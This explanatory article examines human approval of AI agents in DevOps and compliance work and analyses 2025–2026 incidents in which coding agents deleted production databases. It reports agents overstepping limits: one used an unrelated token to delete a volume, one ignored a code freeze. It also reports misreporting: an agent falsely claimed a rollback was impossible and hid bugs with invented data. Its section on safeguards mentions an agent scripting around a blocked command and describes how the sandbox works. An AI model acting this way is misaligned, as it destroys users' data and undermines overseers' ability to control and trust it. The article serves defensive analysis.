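# Human sign-off for AI in DevOps and regulatory compliance automation

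## How changes and compliance decisions are made, checked and undone

Human sign-off means that a named person approves an action before it takes effect. Organisations have long required it in DevOps and compliance, two kinds of work that software now largely carries out. DevOps is the practice of building, releasing and running software as one continuous, largely automated process. Compliance automation is the use of software to check, document or decide whether a person or organisation meets a legal or contractual rule. In both, companies and public bodies have begun to hand steps to AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands or calling other software as well as by writing text.

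DevOps and compliance automation overlap. Microsoft lists tightening security settings across dozens of storage accounts as one job of its Azure cloud agent, so a failed compliance check can lead directly to a change in running systems.

### From a request to production

An online shop might want its password-reset links to expire after one hour instead of a day. Someone writes the request down, and a developer edits the code on a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the shared version untouched. The developer then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the edit into the shared code. In code review, a colleague reads the changed lines and approves them or asks for corrections. Automated tests run the program and check that it behaves as expected, for example that a 61-minute-old link no longer works. After the merge, the new version goes to staging, a copy of the system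 used for testing, and then to production, the live system that serves real users and holds their data.

An agent can now take the developer's place in nearly all of this. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that built an internal product with no hand-written code. Over five months, a handful of engineers directed OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, through about 1,500 pull requests. From a single prompt, the agent can reproduce a reported bug, write a fix, start the application to confirm that the fix works, open the pull request, answer comments, repair a failed build and merge the result. People may review the pull requests but don't have to. Lopopolo cautions that this depends on heavy investment in one particular repository, which holds the code and its history. The product's users were also forgiving, since they were OpenAI staff and some outside testers.

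Many organisations apply separation of duties in code review, the rule that whoever makes a change may not be the only one to approve it. NIST's *SoD*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, gives the example that a person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. The code-hosting service GitHub applies the same idea to its own agent, Copilot. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, when a repository requires approvals, they must come from someone other than the person who asked Copilot for the change.

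That reviewer no longer has to be human. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announces an option that lets administrators count Copilot's approval towards the required number. The option is off by default, administrators can limit it to certain files, and an approval lapses when someone adds new code. Where the option is on and a repository requires only one approval, Copilot can supply it. OpenAI says Codex was already reviewing all of its internal pull requests by December 2025, though an advisory review has less force than an approval that counts towards the merge requirement.

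The reason for these options is the growing volume of code. In *AI in SRE*, a Google paper on keeping large services running, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues expect four to ten times as much code, though that multiple is a target. They argue that reviewers who have to read it all line by line will tire and approve changes without looking. They would have engineers approve the design and the safety limits before an agent writes anything, and would separate duties between machines by isolating the agent that writes the code from the agent that tests or reviews it. The paper doesn't measure reviewers' accuracy. Isolation is also a limited substitute for a second person, since two agents built on the same model may share a blind spot even if neither sees the other's work.

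By default, GitHub's test workflows also wait for someone to click an approval button before they run on Copilot's changes, because the workflows may hold passwords and access tokens. This wait delays test results, and GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) describes a setting that lets administrators remove the approval step. A sandbox is another way to contain the risk. It enforces limits on the files, networks and credentials a program can reach. Lopopolo's team starts a separate copy of the application, including its logs, for every change and discards it when the task ends. This copy is a sandbox only if something prevents the agent from reaching beyond it.

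A change that passes every test can still be unsafe. Google's *Canarying Releases* points out that test environments never match production exactly and that tests do not cover every situation. A contributor to AWS re:Post, a forum for customers of Amazon's cloud business AWS, says that staging drifts away from production. (The same contributor uses an AWS agent, still in preview, to judge whether a change is ready for release before it is merged.) Many teams therefore use a staged rollout. They release a change first to a small share of machines or users, called the canary, and widen the release only if measurements stay normal. In Google's example, a faulty version fails 20% of the requests it receives, but it receives only 5% of the traffic, so 1% of all requests fail.

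In an example release path from AWS, a change passes automated tests in one environment and moves to a second, which spans two regions. A person then approves it manually, as the last step before it reaches real users, and it goes to six production regions in three waves of two. If a fault appears after that, the team can roll the system back to its state before the change. If the developers built the new feature behind a flag, a setting that turns it on or off, they can switch it off without a rollback, as AWS notes in its deployment guidance.

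### Infrastructure as code

The shop's servers, databases and networks also change, and many teams change them by editing text files. In this practice, called infrastructure as code, the files describe the systems that should exist, and a tool such as HashiCorp's Terraform makes the real ones match. HashiCorp's *Core Terraform Workflow Overview* divides the work into three steps, which are to write the files, plan and apply. The plan is a dry run, which reports what a change would do without making it.

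HashiCorp's *Change infrastructure* gives a small example of a change made with Terraform. A file describes one container (a self-contained package in which a program runs) that serves a web page on port 8000. A port is a numbered entrance for network traffic. The user edits the file to change the port to 8080. Terraform cannot alter the port of an existing container, so its plan marks the container "must be replaced" and lists 1 to add, 0 to change and 1 to destroy, although the user never asked to delete anything. Terraform continues only if the user enters "yes", and it destroys the old container one second later.

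This is harmless for a container that holds no data. The same mark beside a database could mean losing everything in it, unless a backup existed elsewhere. Whoever approves the plan has to notice one line and know what the object contains.

The Terraform plan a team approves may not be the one that runs. Teams usually review a plan with the pull request, but other changes may land before the merge, or someone may alter a server by hand, so HashiCorp advises them to review the final plan as well. Teams can also save a plan and apply the saved version, as HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* describes, and Terraform then makes only the changes listed in it.

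A plan also depends on the state file, which links each item in the configuration files to a real object. HashiCorp's *State* warns that a team that keeps this file on a single computer risks losing it. Without it, Terraform cannot match the running servers to the configuration, and its next plan would propose to create them all again. An agent with the right credentials can write the configuration files, run the plan and type the "yes" to approve it, and Terraform does not check whether a person typed it.

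### The path of a compliance decision

A compliance decision also moves through steps: a rule, evidence, a flag, a decision, a record and, if the person affected objects, an appeal. Suppose a rule grants a benefit to households with a monthly income below 2,000 euros. The evidence is the 1,800 euros the claimant declared and the 2,300 euros the tax office has on file. A program compares the two and raises a flag. The flag is a reason to look further but does not yet show that anyone broke the rule, since an employer may have paid two months' wages at once, or the file may belong to someone else with the same name. A caseworker asks for payslips, decides, and records the evidence and the reason. If the claimant appeals, whoever hears the appeal can see what the caseworker knew.

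The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, recommends in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a system pass a case to a person when, for example, income records conflict with declared income. It warns that a program may register high uncertainty and still issue a decision if its designers gave it no way to hand the case over.

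So far, the agents in published examples work mostly at the evidence step. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, describes a system at Bank of Singapore that reads clients' tax filings, company reports and property documents and drafts a memo on where their wealth came from, which designated reviewers validate and approve. In another IMDA case, the firm Cyber Sierra built an agent that answers security and compliance questionnaires for a financial institution in Hong Kong, and cut a task of more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. Early on, the agent gave wrong answers because it drew on expired documents. To catch such an error, a reviewer who saw only a fluent answer would have had to open the source document and check its date. The developers fixed the problem by restricting the agent to current documents.

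A signature at the decision step proves little on its own. If a caseworker accepts a result mainly because the system produced it, the process is in effect automated, and the EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, the EDPS's later checklist for organisations covers logs, escalation procedures, appeal mechanisms, and whether the people in charge have authority to override or suspend the system.

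### Three kinds of human oversight

People can oversee an automated action in three ways. They can require a person to approve it before it happens. They can let it take effect and have a person check every case or a sample later. Or they can leave individual actions unexamined but give someone the power to halt the system or undo what it did. Appeals belong to this third kind, and their drawback is that the person harmed has to start them.

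IMDA's framework has four levels, and the first three differ mainly in which actions need prior approval: every action, significant ones such as writing to a database, or only critical ones such as deleting it. At the fourth level, the agent finishes its task without approval, and people may audit its actions later. The EDPS considers oversight of the running system potentially the most consequential, because a person can still step in before an output takes effect. But prior approval also takes the most effort, and whether a less demanding kind of oversight is enough depends on reversibility, speed and blast radius, which is how much of a system, and how many people, one wrong action can affect.

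Reviewing a change or decision afterwards works only if someone can repair the error. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can be rescheduled, with one that sends emails to outsiders. Lopopolo defends his team's light checks before a merge by arguing that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". For code this is often right, since the repository keeps every earlier version, but rolling back code does not restore deleted customer records. Papapanagiotou and colleagues add that rollback gets harder as changes become more frequent, because if dozens of other changes have followed the faulty one, returning to the old version may also remove the security fixes among them. Compliance decisions can also be less reversible than they look. An authority can restore a benefit after six months, but the claimant may have missed the rent in the meantime.

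Speed makes it harder for people both to approve actions and to stop them. Someone who spends 30 seconds on each request can review 120 an hour. If an agent produces more than that, either the requests queue or the checks get shorter. This is likely to cause approval fatigue, the loss of attention in people who must approve many routine actions. The power to stop an action doesn't help when the harm is instant. No one could have halted the destruction of HashiCorp's container halfway, because it took one second. The power to stop suits actions that unfold over time, such as a release in waves or a batch of letters sent over several days.

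Finding a fault late does more harm when the blast radius is large, and reviewing only a sample of decisions can find faults very late. If one decision in a hundred is wrong and a reviewer checks 100 at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one error is about 63%. If one in a thousand is wrong, the chance falls to about 10% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). Sampling can therefore find faults that a program repeats across many cases, but it is close to useless against a single disastrous command.

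Staged rollouts, sandboxes and least privilege (giving a person or program only the access its task needs) limit the damage an error can do, whether or not anyone is paying attention. IMDA advises organisations to enforce such limits in the system around the agent, because an agent that cannot call a tool is safer than one instructed not to call it.

EDPS (2026) concludes that oversight should be proportionate to risk, with formal and fail-safe procedures where people's rights are at stake and lighter ones elsewhere. Dayos, a software company described in IMDA's framework, applied this principle when it introduced an agent for internal IT requests. It sorted the requests by scoring each type on the severity of a mistake, reversibility, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, including password resets, go through without an engineer, and a reviewer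 audits a selection biweekly. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve before it runs. The agent may not handle the last 10%, which includes releases to production and changes to permissions.

Dayos places access requests in the first group, as fully reversible, but this is open to doubt. An administrator can revoke access in a moment, but that does not recover anything the wrong person copied before the next audit.

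## Two production databases deleted by coding agents in 2026

On 26 February 2026, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, which runs free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. On 24 April, the agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Both companies got their data back. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) also cites an earlier case, in which an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted production data in 2025. The founders of DataTalks.Club and PocketOS both described the 2026 deletions in detail, and PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, published its own account.

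### DataTalks.Club: the wrong state file

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Alexey Grigorev (2026) explains that he was moving a website, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS, where he already ran the DataTalks.Club course platform and managed it with Terraform. Claude Code advised him to keep the new site separate, but he added it to the existing Terraform setup so that the two could share a private network, which saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

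Grigorev had also just changed computers. He believed he had stored Terraform's state file online, but it was still on the old machine, so Terraform planned to build everything again. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalls seeing a plan with about a hundred new resources when he expected five or six. He had no chance to reject it because he was running Claude Code in a mode that skips permission prompts, which people often use to avoid approval fatigue, and the agent was already applying the plan when he noticed the number. By the time he stopped the agent, it had created some duplicate resources.

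He then asked the agent to work out which resources were new and delete only those, using AWS's command-line tool. He told Rootly that he also ordered it not to touch production and to show him the list first. Meanwhile, he fetched the Terraform folder from the old computer as an archive and pointed the agent to it for comparison. He didn't realize that the cleanup was still running, or that the agent had unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole course platform.

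The agent then said it would run `terraform destroy`, because Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them more cleanly. This command deletes everything listed in the state file. Grigorev writes that the idea "looked logical", and he let it run. It would have been logical before the swap, when the state file listed only the duplicates. By then the file listed the production database, network, servers and load balancers, and the command deleted them all.

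The automatic snapshots, copies of the database that AWS saved each night, disappeared too. The platform held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, and the table of course answers alone contained 1,943,200 rows. Around midnight Grigorev upgraded his AWS support plan, which added about 10% to his bill, and an engineer replied within 40 minutes. AWS found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see from his account and had not known existed, and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion.

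Grigorev was watching throughout and could have stopped the command, but he judged only the deletion method, which he had no reason to doubt. He needed to see which resources the command would delete, but according to his timeline it ran with automatic approval, so Terraform did not wait for confirmation.

### PocketOS: a token for something else

The agent at PocketOS was working on a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane says that the agent set out, unasked, to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway stores a database. The agent looked for an API token, a string that works like a password when one program sends commands to another, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web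 domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete volumes. The agent used it to send a single request to delete the production volume. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

Users had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through Railway's dashboard, but deletions through the API took effect immediately, without confirmation. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's explanation that automated build and release scripts rely on the API to carry out any command with a valid token.

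The next morning, a Saturday, drivers came to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old, so he spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it has unlimited powers. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered tokens confined to one workspace, project or environment, such as staging, and that this one covered the whole account, the widest scope available. He concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. They are partly talking about different limits, because the narrower tokens restrict where the holder can act, while Crane wanted to restrict what the holder can do there. PocketOS needed its token to manage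 domains, presumably in production, so even a token confined to that environment might have been able to delete the database.

The accounts of the backups are harder to reconcile. Crane says that Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, so they were deleted too. Railway had warned in its documentation before the incident that "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." But Abdelwahab says that the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, even for customers who have not set up any. He does not say which copy Railway used.

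Crane and Railway both say the data was recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a post dated 27 April in which Crane thanks God for the recovery. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News his team restored the backups 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. Before that, Crane had waited more than 30 hours after the deletion without knowing whether Railway could recover anything.

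A customer could not have counted on such a rescue. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer deleted the wrong production volume through the same API call and asked for help on the company's forum. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and did not mention disaster backups (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). If Railway did keep these backups for every customer, that database may also have been recoverable.

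### Exceeding the task and mistaking the target

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

- **Overeager behaviour.** The agent is pursuing the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a credential it happened to find.
- **Honest mistakes.** The agent misjudges the blast radius, for example by treating a shared resource as one that exists only for tests.
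- **Prompt injection.** Someone has planted instructions in a file, web page or tool output, and they divert the agent from its task.
- **A misaligned model.** The agent pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic says it does not currently see this in practice, though it has an obvious interest in the matter.

Neither founder reports planted instructions or any sign of a separate goal, which leaves the first two.

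The PocketOS incident is a clear case of overeager behaviour. Anthropic describes a very similar episode from its own incident log, in which an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) formally defines an action as overeager if the user's prompt does not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a place marked in advance as sensitive, such as a folder of access keys. Actions that the agent considers but does not take don't count.

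In one of the study's tests, a user casually asks the agent to clean up a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one is the only copy of some production credentials. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five. The automatic success check still passed because the rubbish was gone.

Stating the limits of a task does seem to help. The researchers ran 500 such scenarios in roughly 7,500 trials, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of the field. When they removed the sentence stating what the agent was authorised to do, Claude Code's rate of overeager actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. The survey interprets this as the agent responding to the sentence itself rather than working out the boundaries from the task.

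If so, written limits work only as well as they are worded. PocketOS had rules against guessing and against destructive commands that the user had not requested. The second rule, as the agent later quoted it, covered git commands, which manage versions of code. It did not mention databases, though a person would have seen that deleting one is worse than running a destructive git command. Agents can also read too much into an instruction. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken monitoring.

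The DataTalks.Club deletion was closer to an honest mistake. Grigorev had asked for a deletion and accepted the command, so it was arguably inside A. The trouble was that the state file no longer described what he and the agent were treating it as describing. (Unpacking the archive over the live state file did go beyond the comparison he had asked for.)

Terraform makes this kind of mistake easy, as HashiCorp's container example showed. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, includes a developer who wanted help with passwordless login. The agent edited the Terraform configuration, and the change replaced the user pool, where Amazon's login service keeps its accounts. The developer said that this had destroyed user data and that a later plan would have deleted the pool again. Newer models can still confuse one system with another. A report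 by Antipov on a Russian security news site, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026), describes how Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one in July 2026, and backups saved only part of the data.

PocketOS may have involved a mistake of this kind too. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. But ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* cautions that an agent can later produce a fluent explanation that has no causal connection to what it did, and recommends relying on session logs. The guess is therefore only a plausible explanation, unlike the request and the token, which are established facts.

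A reviewer asked to sign off can catch overreach more easily than a mistaken target. If the agent at PocketOS had asked Crane for permission to delete a volume with the domain token, he could have refused without knowing which volume it was, because nobody had asked for a deletion. At DataTalks.Club, the person in charge shared the agent's mistake, so he would probably have approved `terraform destroy` again if asked once more, unless the request listed the production database among the resources to be deleted.

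### What the new safeguards would have changed

Grigorev started working on safeguards while he was still waiting for AWS, and Railway changed its API within days. The table lists the changes they made and one that Railway has only promised to look into.

| Safeguard | Effect it would have had |
|---|---|
| **DataTalks.Club** | |
| State file stored online, in Amazon's S3 storage service | Terraform would have recognised the existing servers, so there would have been no duplicates to clean up. |
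| Separate Terraform project for the new site | An empty state file would have been correct, and the new site's plan would not have included the course platform. |
| Agent may not write files or run commands; Grigorev reviews every plan and runs it himself | The agent could not have swapped the state file or run the destroy command. |
| Deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS | The attempt to delete the database would have failed until someone switched the protection off. |
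| Backups in S3, independent of the database and of Terraform | The database would still have gone, but Grigorev could have restored it himself. |
| Nightly test restore into a second database | A recent working copy would probably have survived, because Terraform did not manage it. |
| **PocketOS (changes by Railway)** | |
| 48-hour delay for volume deletions through the API | Crane could have undone the deletion himself. |
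| The same delay for the backups | The backups would have remained available to him. |
| Clearer choice of token scope (under review) | Crane might have picked a narrower token, though perhaps not one too narrow to delete the volume. |

Grigorev's restore test runs at about 3 a.m., an hour after the nightly backup. A script creates a new database from the backup, counts the rows in one table to confirm that the data is readable, and then stops the database to save money. The copy stays until the next night's copy replaces it. This is a good way to find a corrupt backup, but it would not have revealed the weakness that hurt him in February, because the snapshots would have passed every night until they disappeared with the database. Protecting against that requires a backup that remains when the database is deleted.

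Railway's guide to the Postgres database, *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, now gives similar advice. It calls a backup that nobody has restored "unverified" and recommends restoring a copy into a scratch database, comparing row counts with production, and recording how long the restore took and how old the copy was. PocketOS had only a three-month-old copy until Railway stepped in. The guide still warns that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and that only exported copies kept elsewhere survive the deletion of a volume or project. Its sample script can send those copies to a storage bucket in the same Railway project. An agent with an account-wide token could presumably delete that bucket too, so an outside provider looks safer.

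Crane had asked that destructive API calls require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. Railway instead chose the delay, which it announced in its *Changelog #0288* (2026) a week after the deletion. The delay lets existing scripts keep working, and nobody has to be available to approve each request, but someone has to notice the loss within 48 hours. PocketOS would have noticed immediately because its customers could not work. If the volume had held old invoices that nobody opens until the end of the year, the delay would probably have expired before anyone noticed.

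### Were these ordinary access-control errors?

Many readers of Crane's post thought the agent was irrelevant, because someone had left a powerful credential in a file and the hosting company had let that credential delete everything. ServiceNow, which sells software for controlling agents, also blames the architecture rather than the model. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) analyses the incident from an insurer's point of view and finds that two layers failed to enforce the boundary around production: the agent could reach a token with broad permissions, and the backups could be lost along with the data. The customer who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April reports doing it personally, so the API was also dangerous when people used it.

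The objection is right about the remedy for PocketOS, since a token limited to managing domains would not have let the agent delete the database. But it does not explain why the weakness led to a deletion that afternoon. The customer of 13 April meant to delete a volume and picked the wrong one, whereas nobody at PocketOS meant to delete anything. An ordinary script would have stopped at the credential mismatch, and a developer who came across a token for web domains would have had little reason to try it on a storage volume. Abdelwahab makes a related point, that the link between instructions and actions is "looser" for an agent than for a person. A forgotten credential is therefore more dangerous once an agent can search for it and try it out.

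The objection fits DataTalks.Club less well. Grigorev was entitled to delete his own servers, and he chose to let the agent act with his permissions. AWS received valid requests from an authorised account and could not tell that the state file was the wrong one. Grigorev does not blame Claude, but he told Rootly that, working by hand, he would never have unpacked the production state into that folder and then run the command.

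Grigorev says separate AWS accounts for development and production would have made the deletion technically impossible. He prefers such boundaries to blocking particular commands. He retells a story from Twitter in which a user blocked a file-deletion command and OpenAI's Codex wrote a short program that did the same thing.

Even so, Grigorev kept a single account because he works alone and did not want the extra upkeep. He also decided against Atlantis, a tool that would have let Terraform change production only through an approved request, because he would have been approving his own requests. Separation of duties takes at least two people. Someone who works alone can slow down and reread the plan but has no colleague to catch a mistaken belief, and so relies more on deletion protection and independent backups. Grigorev acknowledges that an explicit command can turn deletion protection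 off, and an agent with his full credentials could issue that command. The backups are safe from such an agent only if those credentials cannot delete them too.

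## Keeping an agent away from live systems: Replit and Claude Code

In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database that its user had told it not to touch. The user, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, was trying out "vibe coding", in which a person describes an app in ordinary language and an AI system writes it. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, but he could enforce it only by telling the agent.

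### A freeze made of instructions

According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, instructions in a file called replit.md required the agent to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. SaaStr also counts eleven separate warnings in capital letters. The agent nevertheless ran `npm run db:push`, a script developers commonly use to make a database's tables match the code. The deleted data included 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

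The agent could reach this data because Replit then used the same database for previews, tests and the live app, which SaaStr says it never suspected. Only the freeze therefore protected the live records while the agent experimented. A list of forbidden deletion commands might not have helped either, since the name `db:push` doesn't suggest a deletion.

When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" because the database appeared empty. As in the PocketOS case, an agent's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its action. If the database did look empty, something else may already have gone wrong. The Stack points out that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders can't settle this.

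The agent then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his 19 July post reporting that the rollback had worked. The Stack is unsympathetic because Replit's quick-start guide already explained that a rollback also reverses database changes. SaaStr replies, in effect, that the agent had no access to that documentation. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such an answer instead of relying on it.

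False reports from an agent can also undermine sign-off. Lemkin says that before the deletion, the agent had covered up bugs with invented data and wrongly reported that almost all systems were working. A reviewer who relied on the agent's own test report would have approved a release with those bugs in it.

The Stack also doubts that "production" is the right word for what it considers a pet project, and Lemkin called it a demo app, though one with real data. But other Replit apps had the same setup. Replit wrote in an announcement, listed by the news aggregator PulseAugur, that "until now" its apps had used a single database.

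### What Replit changed

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never have been possible. He announced that Replit had begun separating development and production databases automatically and was working on staging environments and a mode for planning without changing code. Replit's release notes, *August 1, 2025* (2025), add that the agent could now consult Replit's documentation and that a redesigned screen made the two databases easier to tell apart.

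According to Replit's current documentation, every app has a development database and, once published, a production database. The app finds its database through a setting called `DATABASE_URL`, which has one value in the workspace, where the agent operates, and another in the published app. The same code therefore uses test data in the workspace and live data in the published app. The agent cannot modify the production database. For most apps it can read the live data, but only through a read replica, a regularly updated copy that accepts no changes. If an agent found an apparently empty table today, it could investigate but could not try to repair the live table.

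The agent's work still reaches production when the user publishes. Any tables or columns the agent has added or removed in the development database are then added or removed in the live one. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a copy of production with the changes made, and applies them to the real database only after the user approves.

This approval is better informed than the one Grigorev gave before he lost his database, but it can still demand a lot of the user. If the agent renames a column from "phone" to "mobile", for example, Replit asks the user to confirm that this is a rename, and drops the column's data if the user doesn't. The user has to know what the agent meant to do, and Replit markets its service to people who have never written code.

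SaaStr doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze. Replit later released Plan Mode, which lets the user and the agent discuss and outline tasks without changing the code, but the user has to select it. The separate databases probably do more to enforce a freeze. As long as publishing requires a person, a user can freeze the live database by not publishing, whatever the agent does in the workspace. The agent can still change the code there.

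Replit's restriction applies only to the production database that Replit manages. If a user has connected an app to a database elsewhere, the user decides what limits to put on that connection. Some apps also shared a database, because under an older system, copying an app also copied its database connection. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases only on 8 June 2026.

Recovery is also more complicated now. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, an ordinary rollback leaves the database alone unless the user asks to include it, and even then it restores only the development copy. The user has to restore production separately, to a chosen point in time. This separation makes sense because someone undoing a bad design change could otherwise erase orders that customers had placed since. But a user in Lemkin's position now has to work out which of two procedures to use.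 If someone removes an entire production database, Replit's support staff can recover it within seven days.

### How Claude Code's sandbox works

Replit hosts both the agent and the database, so it can control what the agent can access. Claude Code often runs on a developer's own computer, alongside private files, access keys and tools that control other systems. By default, it asks permission before changing a file or running most commands. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* presents a sandbox as a remedy for approval fatigue, because the agent can run commands within preset limits without asking each time.

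Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains the mechanism in detail. With the sandbox on and its automatic approval mode selected, a command goes through these steps:

1. The agent issues a shell command, for example to run a project's tests. Claude Code starts the command under restrictions that the operating system enforces, using a feature called Seatbelt on a Mac and a tool called bubblewrap on Linux.
2. The command can write only to the folder the agent is working in and the folders below it. If it tries to change a file anywhere else, the operating system refuses. Reading is less restricted: by default the command can read most of the computer, though the user can block particular folders.
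3. The command has no direct internet connection. Its traffic goes through a proxy, an intermediary program that runs outside the sandbox and compares the requested domain with an approved list. If the domain is new, the user has to decide whether to allow it, unless an administrator has chosen to block all unlisted domains.
4. Every program that the command starts inherits the same limits. This includes Terraform and kubectl, a tool for managing groups of containers.
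5. If a command fails because of the restrictions, the agent may ask to run it outside the sandbox, which by default requires the user's permission. An administrator can remove this option.

The operating system enforces the sandbox, which helps against workarounds like the short program in Grigorev's story about Codex. A rule that blocks commands by their wording has to anticipate every wording, but the sandbox restricts access to the files themselves. It would have stopped that program, like an ordinary deletion command, from deleting files outside the project folder. The program could still have deleted everything inside the folder.

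Anthropic considers a sandbox effective only if it limits both file and network access. Without network limits, an agent could read an access key and send it to a stranger, which is a particular concern when commands can read most of the computer. An agent with unrestricted file access could get around the network limits by changing the parts of the system that control what it may connect to.

In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%, which may leave people more attention for the prompts that remain. But the figure measures only how often developers are interrupted. Anthropic describes the reduction as safe without publishing a comparison of accidents before and after, and it doesn't say how many employees or what kinds of task the figure covers.

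Anthropic notes that the sandbox applies only to shell commands and the processes they start. Claude Code's file-editing tools run outside it, as do the connectors that link the agent to other services. According to a University of Vermont guide, Claude Code checks the file tools against permission rules before they run, while the operating system restricts the shell commands. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside a Linux environment.

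For this reason, Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* advises against relying on the shell sandbox alone when nobody is watching. It recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) or a broader version of the sandbox. In the version that Anthropic documented in May 2026, if the sandbox could not start, Claude Code showed a warning and ran commands without it, unless an administrator had changed the setting. An organisation that drops approvals because it has a sandbox would want Claude Code to block commands by default in that case.

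### Limits on credentials and data

With this kind of sandbox, the PocketOS agent's request to delete the volume would have triggered a prompt if Railway had not been on the approved list. But if Crane had already approved Railway so that the agent could work in staging, the request would probably have gone through, because the built-in proxy checks a request's destination but not its contents. Grigorev's Terraform commands likewise needed to reach AWS. When a task requires a connection to a cloud service, the credential has to limit what the agent can do there.

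Anthropic's cloud version of Claude Code runs the agent in a virtual machine and keeps the user's GitHub token outside it. Inside, the agent has a narrower credential that works only with a proxy. When the agent tries to upload code, the proxy checks details such as whether the code is going to the permitted branch. If the checks pass, the proxy attaches the real token and forwards the request. This arrangement is close to what Crane wanted from Railway.

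Short-lived credentials limit how long an agent can use them. At PocketOS, an agent found a token in a forgotten file. If a token expires an hour after someone creates it, an agent that finds it the next week can't use it, but expiry gives no protection during that hour. A person can also cancel a credential by hand. In August 2026, Replit (2026) added a way to regenerate a production database's credentials, which lets an owner who knows that a credential has been exposed make it useless.

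Read-only access suits the many tasks that require an agent to investigate but not change anything. For example, an agent can look for the cause of a wrong invoice in a read replica without any risk of changing the invoice. The agent can still disclose what it reads, so customer data needs protection from it. Replit says very recent changes may take a moment to appear in its replica, so an agent checking whether a payment has just arrived could get the wrong answer.

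When the agent needs to change data, it can first do so on a copy. Copying a large database in full takes time and storage. Neon, a database company whose technology Replit used for its version history, avoids this with "branches", which start from the original's data and store only later changes. The web-hosting company Netlify uses the same idea in code review. When a developer opens a pull request that alters the database, Netlify applies the change to an isolated copy of the production data, where the team can try out the new version.

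A copy of production can reveal faults that invented test data would miss. Suppose an agent adds a rule that no two accounts may have the same email address. The change succeeds in the development database, which contains ten test accounts with ten different addresses. It fails in production, where 40 customers have registered twice. Replit lists this kind of rule among the changes that need care, along with new required fields in tables that already contain rows. Using a copy protects the live records from damage, but the copy holds the same personal data, so anyone who gives it to an agent still has to control where the agent can send it.

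### When the work has to leave the sandbox

Even a good copy differs from production in ways that can hide a fault. For instance, Replit's publishing process transfers changes to tables and columns but not triggers, which are actions a database performs automatically when data changes. An agent might create a trigger in development that records every price change for the accountants. The trigger works in development, but after publishing, prices change correctly while the record stays empty. A tester could notice this in Replit's preview, but only if they thought to check the record.

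Other faults appear only in live use. A change that finishes quickly on an idle copy may stall an app while thousands of people are writing to the same table. Customers may create a new duplicate account between the test and the release. Teams also usually disconnect a test copy from the real payment service to avoid charging anyone twice, so the test doesn't cover that connection.

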